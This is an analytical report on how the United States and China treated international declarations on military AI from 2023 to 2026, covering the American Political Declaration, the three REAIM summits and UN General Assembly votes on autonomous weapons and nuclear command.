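# American and Chinese positions on international declarations about military AI, 2023 to 2026

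## The American declaration of 2023 and China's absence from it

Armed forces use AI in weapons, but also to sift intelligence, advise commanders, and handle payroll, recruitment and promotion. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have no agreed international definition of such weapons, so two states can both favour "human control" while having quite different weapons in mind.

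The documents in this field differ in legal force. A treaty, or a protocol to one, binds every state that joins it. UN General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, and members can vote for or against them or abstain. Governments endorse a political declaration without a vote by adding their names, sometimes months after its launch, and break no law if they later ignore it.

In Geneva, states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them. In New York, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. Outside the UN, states meet at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which began in 2023 with the Netherlands and South Korea as hosts, and countries that endorsed the American declaration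 hold their own meetings. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, records that talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025.

### The text and what the revision removed

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit. On the same day, more than 60 countries, including China, signed a different document, the summit's Call to Action, according to *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Because the two documents share a place and date, some web pages still wrongly list China as an endorser of the American declaration.

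American officials revised the text with allies and partners over the following months, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the finished version on 1 November 2023 with 32 endorsing states. Some reports gave 31, probably because they left out the United States. Within two weeks, two Pentagon advisers, Steene and Jenks (2023), published a clause-by-clause commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene had helped to develop the declaration, so their reading is close to an official one and shares the official optimism. They state that the declaration neither adds to nor changes states' obligations under international law.

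The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures, lettered A to J. Under Measure A, the general one, a state should make sure its armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice. Under Measure B, which concerns law, militaries should take steps such as legal reviews, in which lawyers check a system against the state's international obligations, and should consider how AI could help them protect civilians. Steene and Jenks count training and channels for reporting violations among the acceptable steps, so a state has some choice in how it follows Measure B.

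Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. C does not cover use in battle, which is addressed by the measures on law, care and training. Under measure D, militaries should take active steps to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks explain the limit to unintended bias with the example of a tool for screening promotions. A military short of air defence officers might deliberately tilt the tool in their favour, which would be consistent with D.

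Three measures cover personnel and documentation. Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" (E). Developers should document their methods and data well enough for the state's own defence staff to audit them, though outsiders gain no right to inspect them (F). Militaries should train those who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking (G).

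The remaining measures are more technical. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use (H), and militaries should test it rigorously within that use for as long as it is in service (I). The second measure depends on the first, because militaries can't properly test a system against a purpose that nobody has written down. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should monitor it in case its safety features degrade. Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks say that safeguards should be stricter when a failure could do more damage. Their example is an automatic self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, which reacts much faster than people monitoring the flight manually. That safeguard involves less human action, which matters when officials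 present the declaration as a text about human responsibility.

None of the ten measures bans a weapon or requires a person to approve each attack. Endorsing states also promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" on how they carry it out. This is the closest the declaration comes to verification, and each government decides what information is appropriate.

The State Department's original February version, which survives as a repost in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), went further in places than the November text. One of its twelve items said states should maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The wording closely followed the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The November text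 has no nuclear provision.

Steene and Jenks give no reason for the deletion, but it may have been meant to attract more endorsers. Among the early endorsers, only the United States, Britain and France acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and those three had already made much the same pledge in 2022, so the item had little to offer other states. Washington still supported the policy in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

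Two less conspicuous edits also loosened the text. The February version said personnel should exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version kept the call for appropriate care but dropped the mention of human judgment. The February version also expected states to build systems that could be disengaged or deactivated, while the November version listed deactivation as one example of a suitable safeguard. After these changes, the word "control" remains only in a phrase about a responsible "human chain of command and control".

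### Directive 3000.09 and "human judgment"

The phrase that disappeared comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit in The Hague. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

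The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible word whose meaning can change with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the situation. They also do not take "judgment" to mean manual control. In their view, a commander who decides when, where and why to launch a weapon has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then picks its own target. Many governments that speak of "human control" want more than that, and the choice between "judgment" and "control" has been disputed for years.

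Other parts of the declaration also draw on Pentagon policy. That policy requires a senior-level review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and another before fielding, and Steene and Jenks cite those reviews as an example of what measure C calls for. They trace measure D to the department's ethical principles for AI. By endorsing the declaration, the United States promised to do roughly what its armed forces already had orders to do, while China would have been promising to follow rules that another military had written for itself.

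The directive was still in force in August 2026, but an update had been ordered. President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to issue one, with a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. On 13 August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version, and no replacement appears to have become public since.

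It is unclear whether the human-judgment phrase will survive an update. Trump's memorandum does not mention it, but he wants systems that respect the chain of command and accuses competitors of using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", which suggests that the administration has not abandoned the idea. Outside the government, the argument is mostly about definitions. The CSIS analysis favours a broader definition that would treat the whole software-run sequence behind a strike as a weapon system, while Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms and keeping the structure.

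### Endorsers, meetings and the Trump administration

The number of endorsers grew quickly at first, then more slowly. By mid-November 2023 it was 45 according to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* and 47 according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, an official Pentagon news story. It was 54 when the endorsers first met in March 2024 and 58 by late 2024.

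Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) counts 161 participants from 60 countries at that first meeting, so at least six governments came without having endorsed the declaration. The participants planned three working groups and picked Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States to lead them. American officials told Breaking Defense, in *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), that the effort would last a year, which would have carried the work to about March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. In UN Web TV's recording *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the organisers of a UN side event listed the group's main activities as expert exchanges, sharing best practices and training for states with less capacity.

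It is unclear whether the Trump administration still upholds the declaration. It seems not to have withdrawn publicly, but Trump's memorandum of June 2026, which sets AI policy across the national security establishment and replaces Biden's memorandum on the subject, does not mention the declaration or its working groups. The only task it gives the Secretary of State is to produce a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI.

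American statements at the UN favour national practice over shared rules. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee on 27 October, cited Trump's AI Action Plan as the basis for bringing AI into the armed forces and predicted that the technology would reduce unintentional harm in war. In explaining its position on a General Assembly resolution on military AI that autumn, the United States rejected any UN effort to assert control over AI and called itself the "gold standard" for the technology's use.

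Much of the declaration's substance survives in American domestic policy. The White House's June memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI systems and rigorous testing, and it holds commanders accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to measure J. Measure D was about minimising unintended bias, whereas Trump's concern is that nobody should "embed ideological bias".

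There is little sign that the meetings are continuing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that the REAIM countries take over some of it. A think tank's wording is weak evidence on its own, but together with the lack of any mention in the June memorandum, it makes "dormant" a fairer description of the declaration than "in force" or "abandoned".

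### Why China stayed out

At the summit in The Hague, China's representative, Jian Tan, argued that countries should oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the United Nations. The South China Morning Post reported that recommendation alongside the American decision to propose its own framework. In October 2023, two weeks before Harris announced the final text, Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and supported discussions on governance within the UN. Neither statement is a point-by-point answer to the American declaration, but they show that China had stated its preference for the UN before the endorsement list existed.

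China's preference for the UN also fits how the declaration works. A state that joined in November 2023 accepted ten measures that American officials had drafted and revised with their partners, and only endorsing states would have a say in refining them. At the UN, China can propose text, amend it and vote on it.

*31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, from the small news site DailyAI, suggests that China and Russia may have objected to who wrote the document more than to its contents. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. China endorsed the Call to Action on the day the United States unveiled its own text, and it endorsed the British-hosted Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at the start of November, just as Harris was announcing the American one. However, both texts are vaguer than the Political Declaration, and Bletchley was not about weapons, so their content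 could also explain why China endorsed them. American authorship is at most part of the explanation, because China has also declined texts that the United States did not write. The Dawn story *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that both powers stayed out of the declaration at the third REAIM summit.

A related reading is that China saw the endorsers as a club of American allies. The membership partly supports this. The endorsers Wang names include Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, though Singapore also joined and neutral Austria took a leading role in the working groups. Beijing has objected to exclusive groups, but it was writing about AI development in general, so applying that objection to this declaration is an inference.

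China may also have objected to the declaration's substance. The analysts in Wang's report thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. This is possible, but the declaration limits very little. The main burdens on the People's Liberation Army would probably have been publicity and regular expert meetings with the Pentagon, and there is no clear Chinese statement objecting to either, or to any of the ten measures. Only the nuclear provision can be roughly tested against the record. If it was the obstacle in February 2023, its removal should have made China more likely to join, but China still did not. A year later Xi affirmed the same principle in a bilateral meeting. Chinese officials have continued to use language broadly compatible with the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility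 Declaration* reports that at the 2026 summit Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry spoke of "human-centered" military AI and urged all countries to be prudent.

There is direct evidence that China preferred the UN, circumstantial evidence that it objected to who wrote the declaration and who had joined it, and hardly any evidence that it disagreed with the measures themselves.

Israel and Ukraine were also missing from the first list, although both relied on American weapons and neither had an obvious reason to resent American authorship. DailyAI thought it more likely that they stayed off because they were using AI in the wars they were fighting, but that is also a guess. Ukraine had not attended the February summit in The Hague either, yet it signed the third REAIM text in 2026. At least a dozen other governments that were missing on 1 November 2023 joined within two weeks, so an absence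 on launch day could reflect administrative delay as easily as policy. China's absence is stronger evidence of policy because it has lasted and because Beijing was recommending a different venue from the start.

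## The REAIM summits of 2023, 2024 and 2026

China never joined the American declaration, but it endorsed the first REAIM document and sent delegations to all three summits. The United States endorsed the first two documents but not the third. Because the United States hosted none of the summits, they are a rough test of how much it mattered to China that the declaration was American.

Published counts of endorsers differ, partly because some states sign late. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister spoke of more than 60 countries in The Hague. A month later, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gave a figure of 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. *Outcome of Responsible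 AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a figure of 61 for Seoul.

On the closing day of the A Coruña summit, Reuters reported that 35 countries had endorsed the declaration. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, put the number at 40. By July, the official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 countries. Reuters described its 35 as about a third of the 85 countries attending, but the share is 41 per cent. The same report also treats the first two summits together and excludes China from the endorsers of both, although China did endorse the document from The Hague.

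| Summit | Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 60 on the closing day; 57 in a count of 13 March 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 on 12 September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on 5 February; 40 on 26 February; 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

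### How the texts changed

None of the three documents is legally binding. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points, many of which endorsers merely "recognise". Human rights experts and academics pointed out at the time that it did nothing about AI-guided drones or weapons that could kill without human intervention, according to the South China Morning Post. The Blueprint for Action, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 points. The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) has 28 paragraphs, with separate recommendations for national policy, international cooperation and work with industry.

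The wording on human responsibility became firmer at each summit. In The Hague, endorsers said they would "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. In Seoul they added that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". The A Coruña text extends accountability to omissions as well as actions, and to the whole life of a system. It also lists ways to find out afterwards who did what, such as audit trails, incident reports, digital forensics and after-action reviews. It encourages each government to appoint an official such as a chief responsible AI officer.

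The language on human control changed less regularly. The Call to Action refers only to "human oversight", with a reminder that people have limited time and capacity. The Blueprint's endorsers went further, calling for appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". That phrase combines "judgement", the Pentagon's preferred word, with "control", which many other governments prefer. Under the Pathways to Action, AI systems that advise on decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the right degree of human involvement depends on the operation, the system's function, and the operator's training and fatigue. These provisions are more detailed than the Blueprint's, but the phrase about control over the use of force is gone. The hosts used stronger language than the document. In Spain's Ministry of Foreign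 Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), officials spoke of preserving human control at all times, especially over the use of force.

Only the Blueprint has a nuclear clause. It describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" for all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Washington had dropped nearly the same wording from its own declaration in November 2023, ten months before it appeared in the Blueprint under different hosts. RSIS (2025) lists the clause among the three points in the Blueprint that could matter most for later norms, along with legal reviews and data governance.

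The clause was missing again in A Coruña. The organisers had set up a Global Commission of experts after the first summit, as the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) announced, and the commission's 2025 report had recommended a much stronger measure, a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. That explanation is plausible for some of them, but the United States had endorsed the clause in Seoul, where Britain was a co-host.

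The summit documents show the steadiest progress on testing. In the Call to Action, endorsers acknowledged in a single sentence that adopting AI without enough testing could cause harm and that adopting it too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage. In Seoul they committed to further discussion of testing protocols, monitoring and national oversight. The Pathways to Action goes further and recommends that militaries write testing into their doctrine and procurement rules, certify systems where appropriate, and tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it. The last recommendation closely resembles measures H and I of the American declaration. The Pathways to Action also warns that fast advances, up to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking whether systems are reliable.

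The provisions for follow-up are the weakest part of all three documents, none of which requires states to report on progress. The Call to Action invites states to write national strategies and keep talking. The Blueprint commits its endorsers to more dialogue and describes the work as "a task of generations". In A Coruña, endorsing states agreed on voluntary confidence-building measures, including table-top exercises, visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Governments would share information on their policies and legal reviews only "where consistent with national security".

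### China's refusal in Seoul

About 30 governments, including China, sent representatives to Seoul but did not back the Blueprint (Lee, 2024, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). China gave no public reason. Its delegation leader, Ma Shengkun of the foreign ministry's arms control department, urged the major powers to be prudent, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race (Global Times, 2024, *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit*). He also recommended risk assessment and training, which are in the Blueprint too.

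A day after the summit, a Chinese broadcaster asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about China's attendance. She answered that the delegation had set out China's principles and that other parties had recognised them well (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). She did not mention the Blueprint. The state-run Global Times accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" the refusal, but did not explain it either.

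The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) offers two possible explanations for why China did not endorse the Blueprint. It reports that observers suspected Beijing wanted to bring AI into its armed forces as fast as possible while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. It also points to China's preference for UN-led frameworks. Neither explanation is fully convincing. The Blueprint is voluntary, and its endorsers stressed that responsible use should not hamper research and development. China's delegate in The Hague had recommended working through the UN in 2023, but China still endorsed the Call to Action that year, so this preference can't by itself account for the change in 2024.

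The wording of the text may have mattered more. Two little-noticed clauses could have been awkward for Beijing. One calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors", which China, itself under American chip controls, might read as an endorsement of export restrictions. Another acknowledges the American declaration as one of several useful initiatives. But neither Ma nor Mao complained about these clauses, and most foreign coverage focused on a third.

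### The nuclear clause and the Lima statement

The headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) made the nuclear clause sound like the whole document. The story contains no Chinese explanation for the refusal, because China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. In 2026, Just Security's preview of the third summit, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, went further and described the nuclear language as the main reason for China's objection, without quoting a Chinese official. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, since China endorsed a text with no nuclear clause and then declined one that had it.

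Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, just over two months after the Seoul summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), both state that the two men agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both add that the leaders wanted military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly. The Chinese state news agency's report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the point about military AI.

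China therefore accepts human control over nuclear use, at least as a stated principle. But the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which makes it much narrower than the Blueprint's clause, which covers every action critical to informing that decision or carrying it out. If a military used AI to sort radar data and warn of incoming missiles, a leader would still decide whether to launch. That would satisfy the Lima wording, but the warning system might well fall under "informing" in the Blueprint. China could have objected to that breadth, or to discussing its arsenal in a document negotiated mostly by states without nuclear weapons, while still supporting what Xi affirmed in Lima.

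China may also have changed its mind. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether it had, and he said he could not speak to China's decision-making. Pressed again, he noted that the two sides had not had this agreement at their summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier, and told reporters to "fill in the gaps". His answer hints that China's position had shifted since November 2023, though not necessarily since Seoul. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China, and says the reluctance may show in the Chinese readout, which puts the nuclear line at the very end of the main text. The placement is weak evidence, especially since the foreign ministry's own overview lists the line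 among the meeting's "common understandings".

China declined to endorse the Pathways to Action at A Coruña, although the document has no nuclear clause. It had also stayed out of the American declaration after the nuclear item was removed. The nuclear clause may have been one obstacle in Seoul, but no public evidence shows that it was the main one, and leaving it out has not so far been enough to win China's endorsement.

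### Why both countries declined in A Coruña

Governments did not publish their reasons for endorsing or declining to endorse the Pathways to Action, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026). The available sources are official statements about military AI in general and a larger amount of commentary.

According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, translated by Geopolitechs, Li Chijiang asked countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep relevant weapon systems under human control at all times. He wanted the UN to play its due role and standards to rest on broad consensus. He also said that China would continue bringing AI into its armed forces without joining an arms race. China had made most of these points in a 2025 paper for the UN, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. A month after the summit, a defence ministry spokesperson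 repeated the demand for human control, as reported in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). On its face, this language is stronger than the text China had declined, which does not require human control over weapons. How much it would restrict in practice depends on which systems Beijing counts as "relevant".

The more specific objections come from Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, whose commentary Geopolitechs summarises separately from the readout. Jin writes that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and saw no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that had moved early. In Jin's view, the framework could entrench Western dominance, and China, which is still catching up, needs room to develop its own systems. *Beijing Daily* is a Communist Party newspaper, so its commentary is unlikely to differ much from what officials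 find acceptable, but it is not a government statement. The complaint about vagueness is hard to reconcile with China's record, since the only REAIM document it endorsed is the vaguest of the three. The worry about early movers is more convincing, because a country that believes it is behind has some reason to avoid even voluntary norms if the leaders helped to shape them.

Official American statements from the period address international rules in general. Just Security reported before the summit that the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and that the new National Defense Strategy dismissed the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. In June the administration still opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, though officials were talking to allies about some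 shared problems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Jin argues that Washington wants to protect its technological lead, keep its freedom of action and write rules only with like-minded countries. This explanation is partly wrong, because Jin describes the United States as refusing "binding" rules and the Pathways to Action is not binding. The preference for like-minded partners fits the Biden years better than 2026, when Washington had also stopped putting much effort into its own declaration.

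Just Security links the absences to the text's more detailed measures. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, also told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This explanation is less convincing for the United States, because legal reviews, operator training and testing against a defined use were already Pentagon policy or part of the American declaration. The administration's dislike of international norm-setting is a simpler explanation, though it is an inference.

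Strained relations with Europe probably affected the number of endorsements more than the American decision itself. Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic ties had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions alarm over a possible American annexation of Greenland and disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. They also noted that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul. Spain's list of endorsers gives some support to this explanation. It includes Britain, France, Germany and Denmark but not Poland or the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, though those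 four may have had other reasons for not endorsing.

### Whether REAIM has a future

In an RSIS commentary, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu argue that REAIM has not necessarily lost its relevance without either great power, because middle powers started the summits and can keep them going. But they see the drop in endorsements as a warning, since signing a non-binding text is an easy way to show support and fewer than half of those attending did so. They think the process lost momentum when the third summit slipped from late 2025 to February 2026. They also say the Pathways to Action omits three of the Global Commission's five main recommendations: the nuclear agreement, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

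The summit ended without a host for the next one. Harjani and Liu want a fourth summit, if there is one, to work on putting existing principles into practice instead of producing another outcome document. Horowitz and Kahn would keep inviting the United States and China without worrying about how much they take part, and they see training and practical guidance for other militaries as the more useful product. This seems a realistic aim for a group of 45 states, but the two leading military AI powers would not share whatever practices the group develops.

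Spain wanted the summit's conclusions to feed into UN debates, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026). RSIS rejects the idea that the UN track drew support away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. Harjani and Liu hoped that a three-day UN exchange in Geneva in June 2026 would revive some of the lost momentum. The United States did not attend the exchange, Arms Control Today (2026) reported. China sent its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, who presented Beijing's proposals for governing military AI, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

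## Votes and statements in the UN General Assembly, 2023 to 2026

A government that dislikes a REAIM document can decline to endorse it without giving a reason, as the United States and China both did in A Coruña. This is harder in the General Assembly, where any member can request a recorded vote. The UN then publishes how each state voted, and many delegations explain their votes in speeches. The full Assembly votes some weeks after the First Committee, and the two totals usually differ slightly because attendance differs.

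### Three series of resolutions

The oldest of the Assembly's three series, led by Austria, is about autonomous weapons. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views in resolution 78/241 of December 2023. Resolution 79/62, a year later, led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The third text, resolution 80/57 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025), sets up no further meetings. It calls on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" and puts the subject on the next year's agenda. It notes the Secretary-General's appeal for a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but does not itself call for one. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for such a treaty, called the result "a modest approach" and was disappointed that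 the Assembly had not demanded urgent negotiations.

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor the series of resolutions on AI in the military domain, which covers uses other than autonomous weapons. The first, 79/239, dates from December 2024. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and to help developing countries by voluntarily sharing knowledge. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report summarising governments' views and cataloguing the norms they had proposed. Its successor, 80/58, added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

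Mexico brought the newest subject to the Assembly in 2025 with Resolution 80/23, on AI in the systems governments use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces. The resolution demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems, including any that use AI. Despite this strong wording, it is a recommendation, like the other resolutions.

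In the table, totals run in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241, autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained |
| 2024 | 79/62, autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Not against |
| 2024 | 79/239, military AI | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | For | For |
| 2025 | 80/57, autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
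| 2025 | 80/58, military AI | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Against | For |
| 2025 | 80/23, nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Against | Probably abstained |

Some of the Chinese entries are inferences, because UN press summaries list the states that opposed a draft, and often those that abstained, but not its supporters. China is in neither group for the two military AI resolutions. It almost certainly supported both, since its delegate spoke at the 2024 committee meeting that approved the first and it voted on other texts at the 2025 Assembly meeting that adopted the second. For resolution 80/23, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists only the nine opponents, which do not include China. But Egypt complained after the committee vote that the nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" on the text, which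 makes Chinese support unlikely.

The UN library's catalogue entry for General Assembly resolution 80/57 lists twelve additional sponsors, including China, Russia and Nicaragua. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Russia voted against the resolution and China and Nicaragua abstained. The entry cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting for these names, but the Assembly voted on the resolution at its 52nd, so the names probably belong to another text.

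In October 2026 the First Committee approved a further resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee's 2025 resolution received 156 (164 in the full Assembly). The seven additional votes may only mean that more delegations were present. The American position does not seem to have softened, since CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome of November's Geneva conference partly to US opposition.

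### Which paragraphs states opposed

States can also request separate votes on single paragraphs, which give a better idea of what they disagreed about. For resolution 80/57, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that the United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on the whole text or on parts of it. In the full Assembly, the call to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to negotiations received five votes against and 14 abstentions. The paragraph noting the Secretary-General's appeal for a treaty received three votes against and 14 abstentions, and the one welcoming the New York consultations received one vote against and 15 abstentions.

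No state requested a separate vote on the paragraph stressing "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" or the one reaffirming that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The contested paragraphs were mainly about where the talks should take place and whether they should lead to a treaty. The wording on humans is so mild that a government could accept it while holding almost any view of human control, so the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that governments agree on the substance.

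Mexico and Egypt made a similar complaint about 80/58, although both voted for it. Mexico regretted the resistance to clear references to significant human control over AI. Egypt objected to human control appearing in a "thinned out manner" and wanted the resolution to define judgement, control and use. A state's vote on either 80/57 or 80/58 is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants strict human control.

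### The American reversal on military AI

The United States voted for the first military AI resolution in 2024 and against the second in 2025. The American delegate warned that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and over American forces, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the 6 November session. The delegate said that settling the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The United States also rejected two paragraphs that applied international human rights law to military AI.

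The 2025 text went a little further than its predecessor. When the Dutch delegate introduced it, he described the Geneva exchanges as its main new element. Governments would discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and "next steps". The UN's disarmament office would then write a factual summary for the First Committee. The exchanges had no mandate to negotiate, and the UN secretariat put their cost at about $78,000. The Dutch delegate also said that the sponsors presumed no fixed endpoint. He meant this to be reassuring, but the United States objected to where the resolution might lead, and an American official could reasonably have worried that a process without an endpoint would grow.

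The human rights paragraphs do not explain the American reversal, because the 2024 resolution, which the United States supported, also applied human rights law to military AI. The United States could also have abstained on the two paragraphs and voted for the resolution as a whole, as India did. India holds much the same legal view as the United States and told the committee that it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

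American policy had changed much more than the text of the resolution. The American delegate began with the Trump administration's general rejection of UN control over AI and only then turned to the resolution. The votes on autonomous weapons suggest the same. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution that led to new consultations in New York, but in 2025 it opposed one that created no new meetings and left the work to Geneva, where Washington can block a decision.

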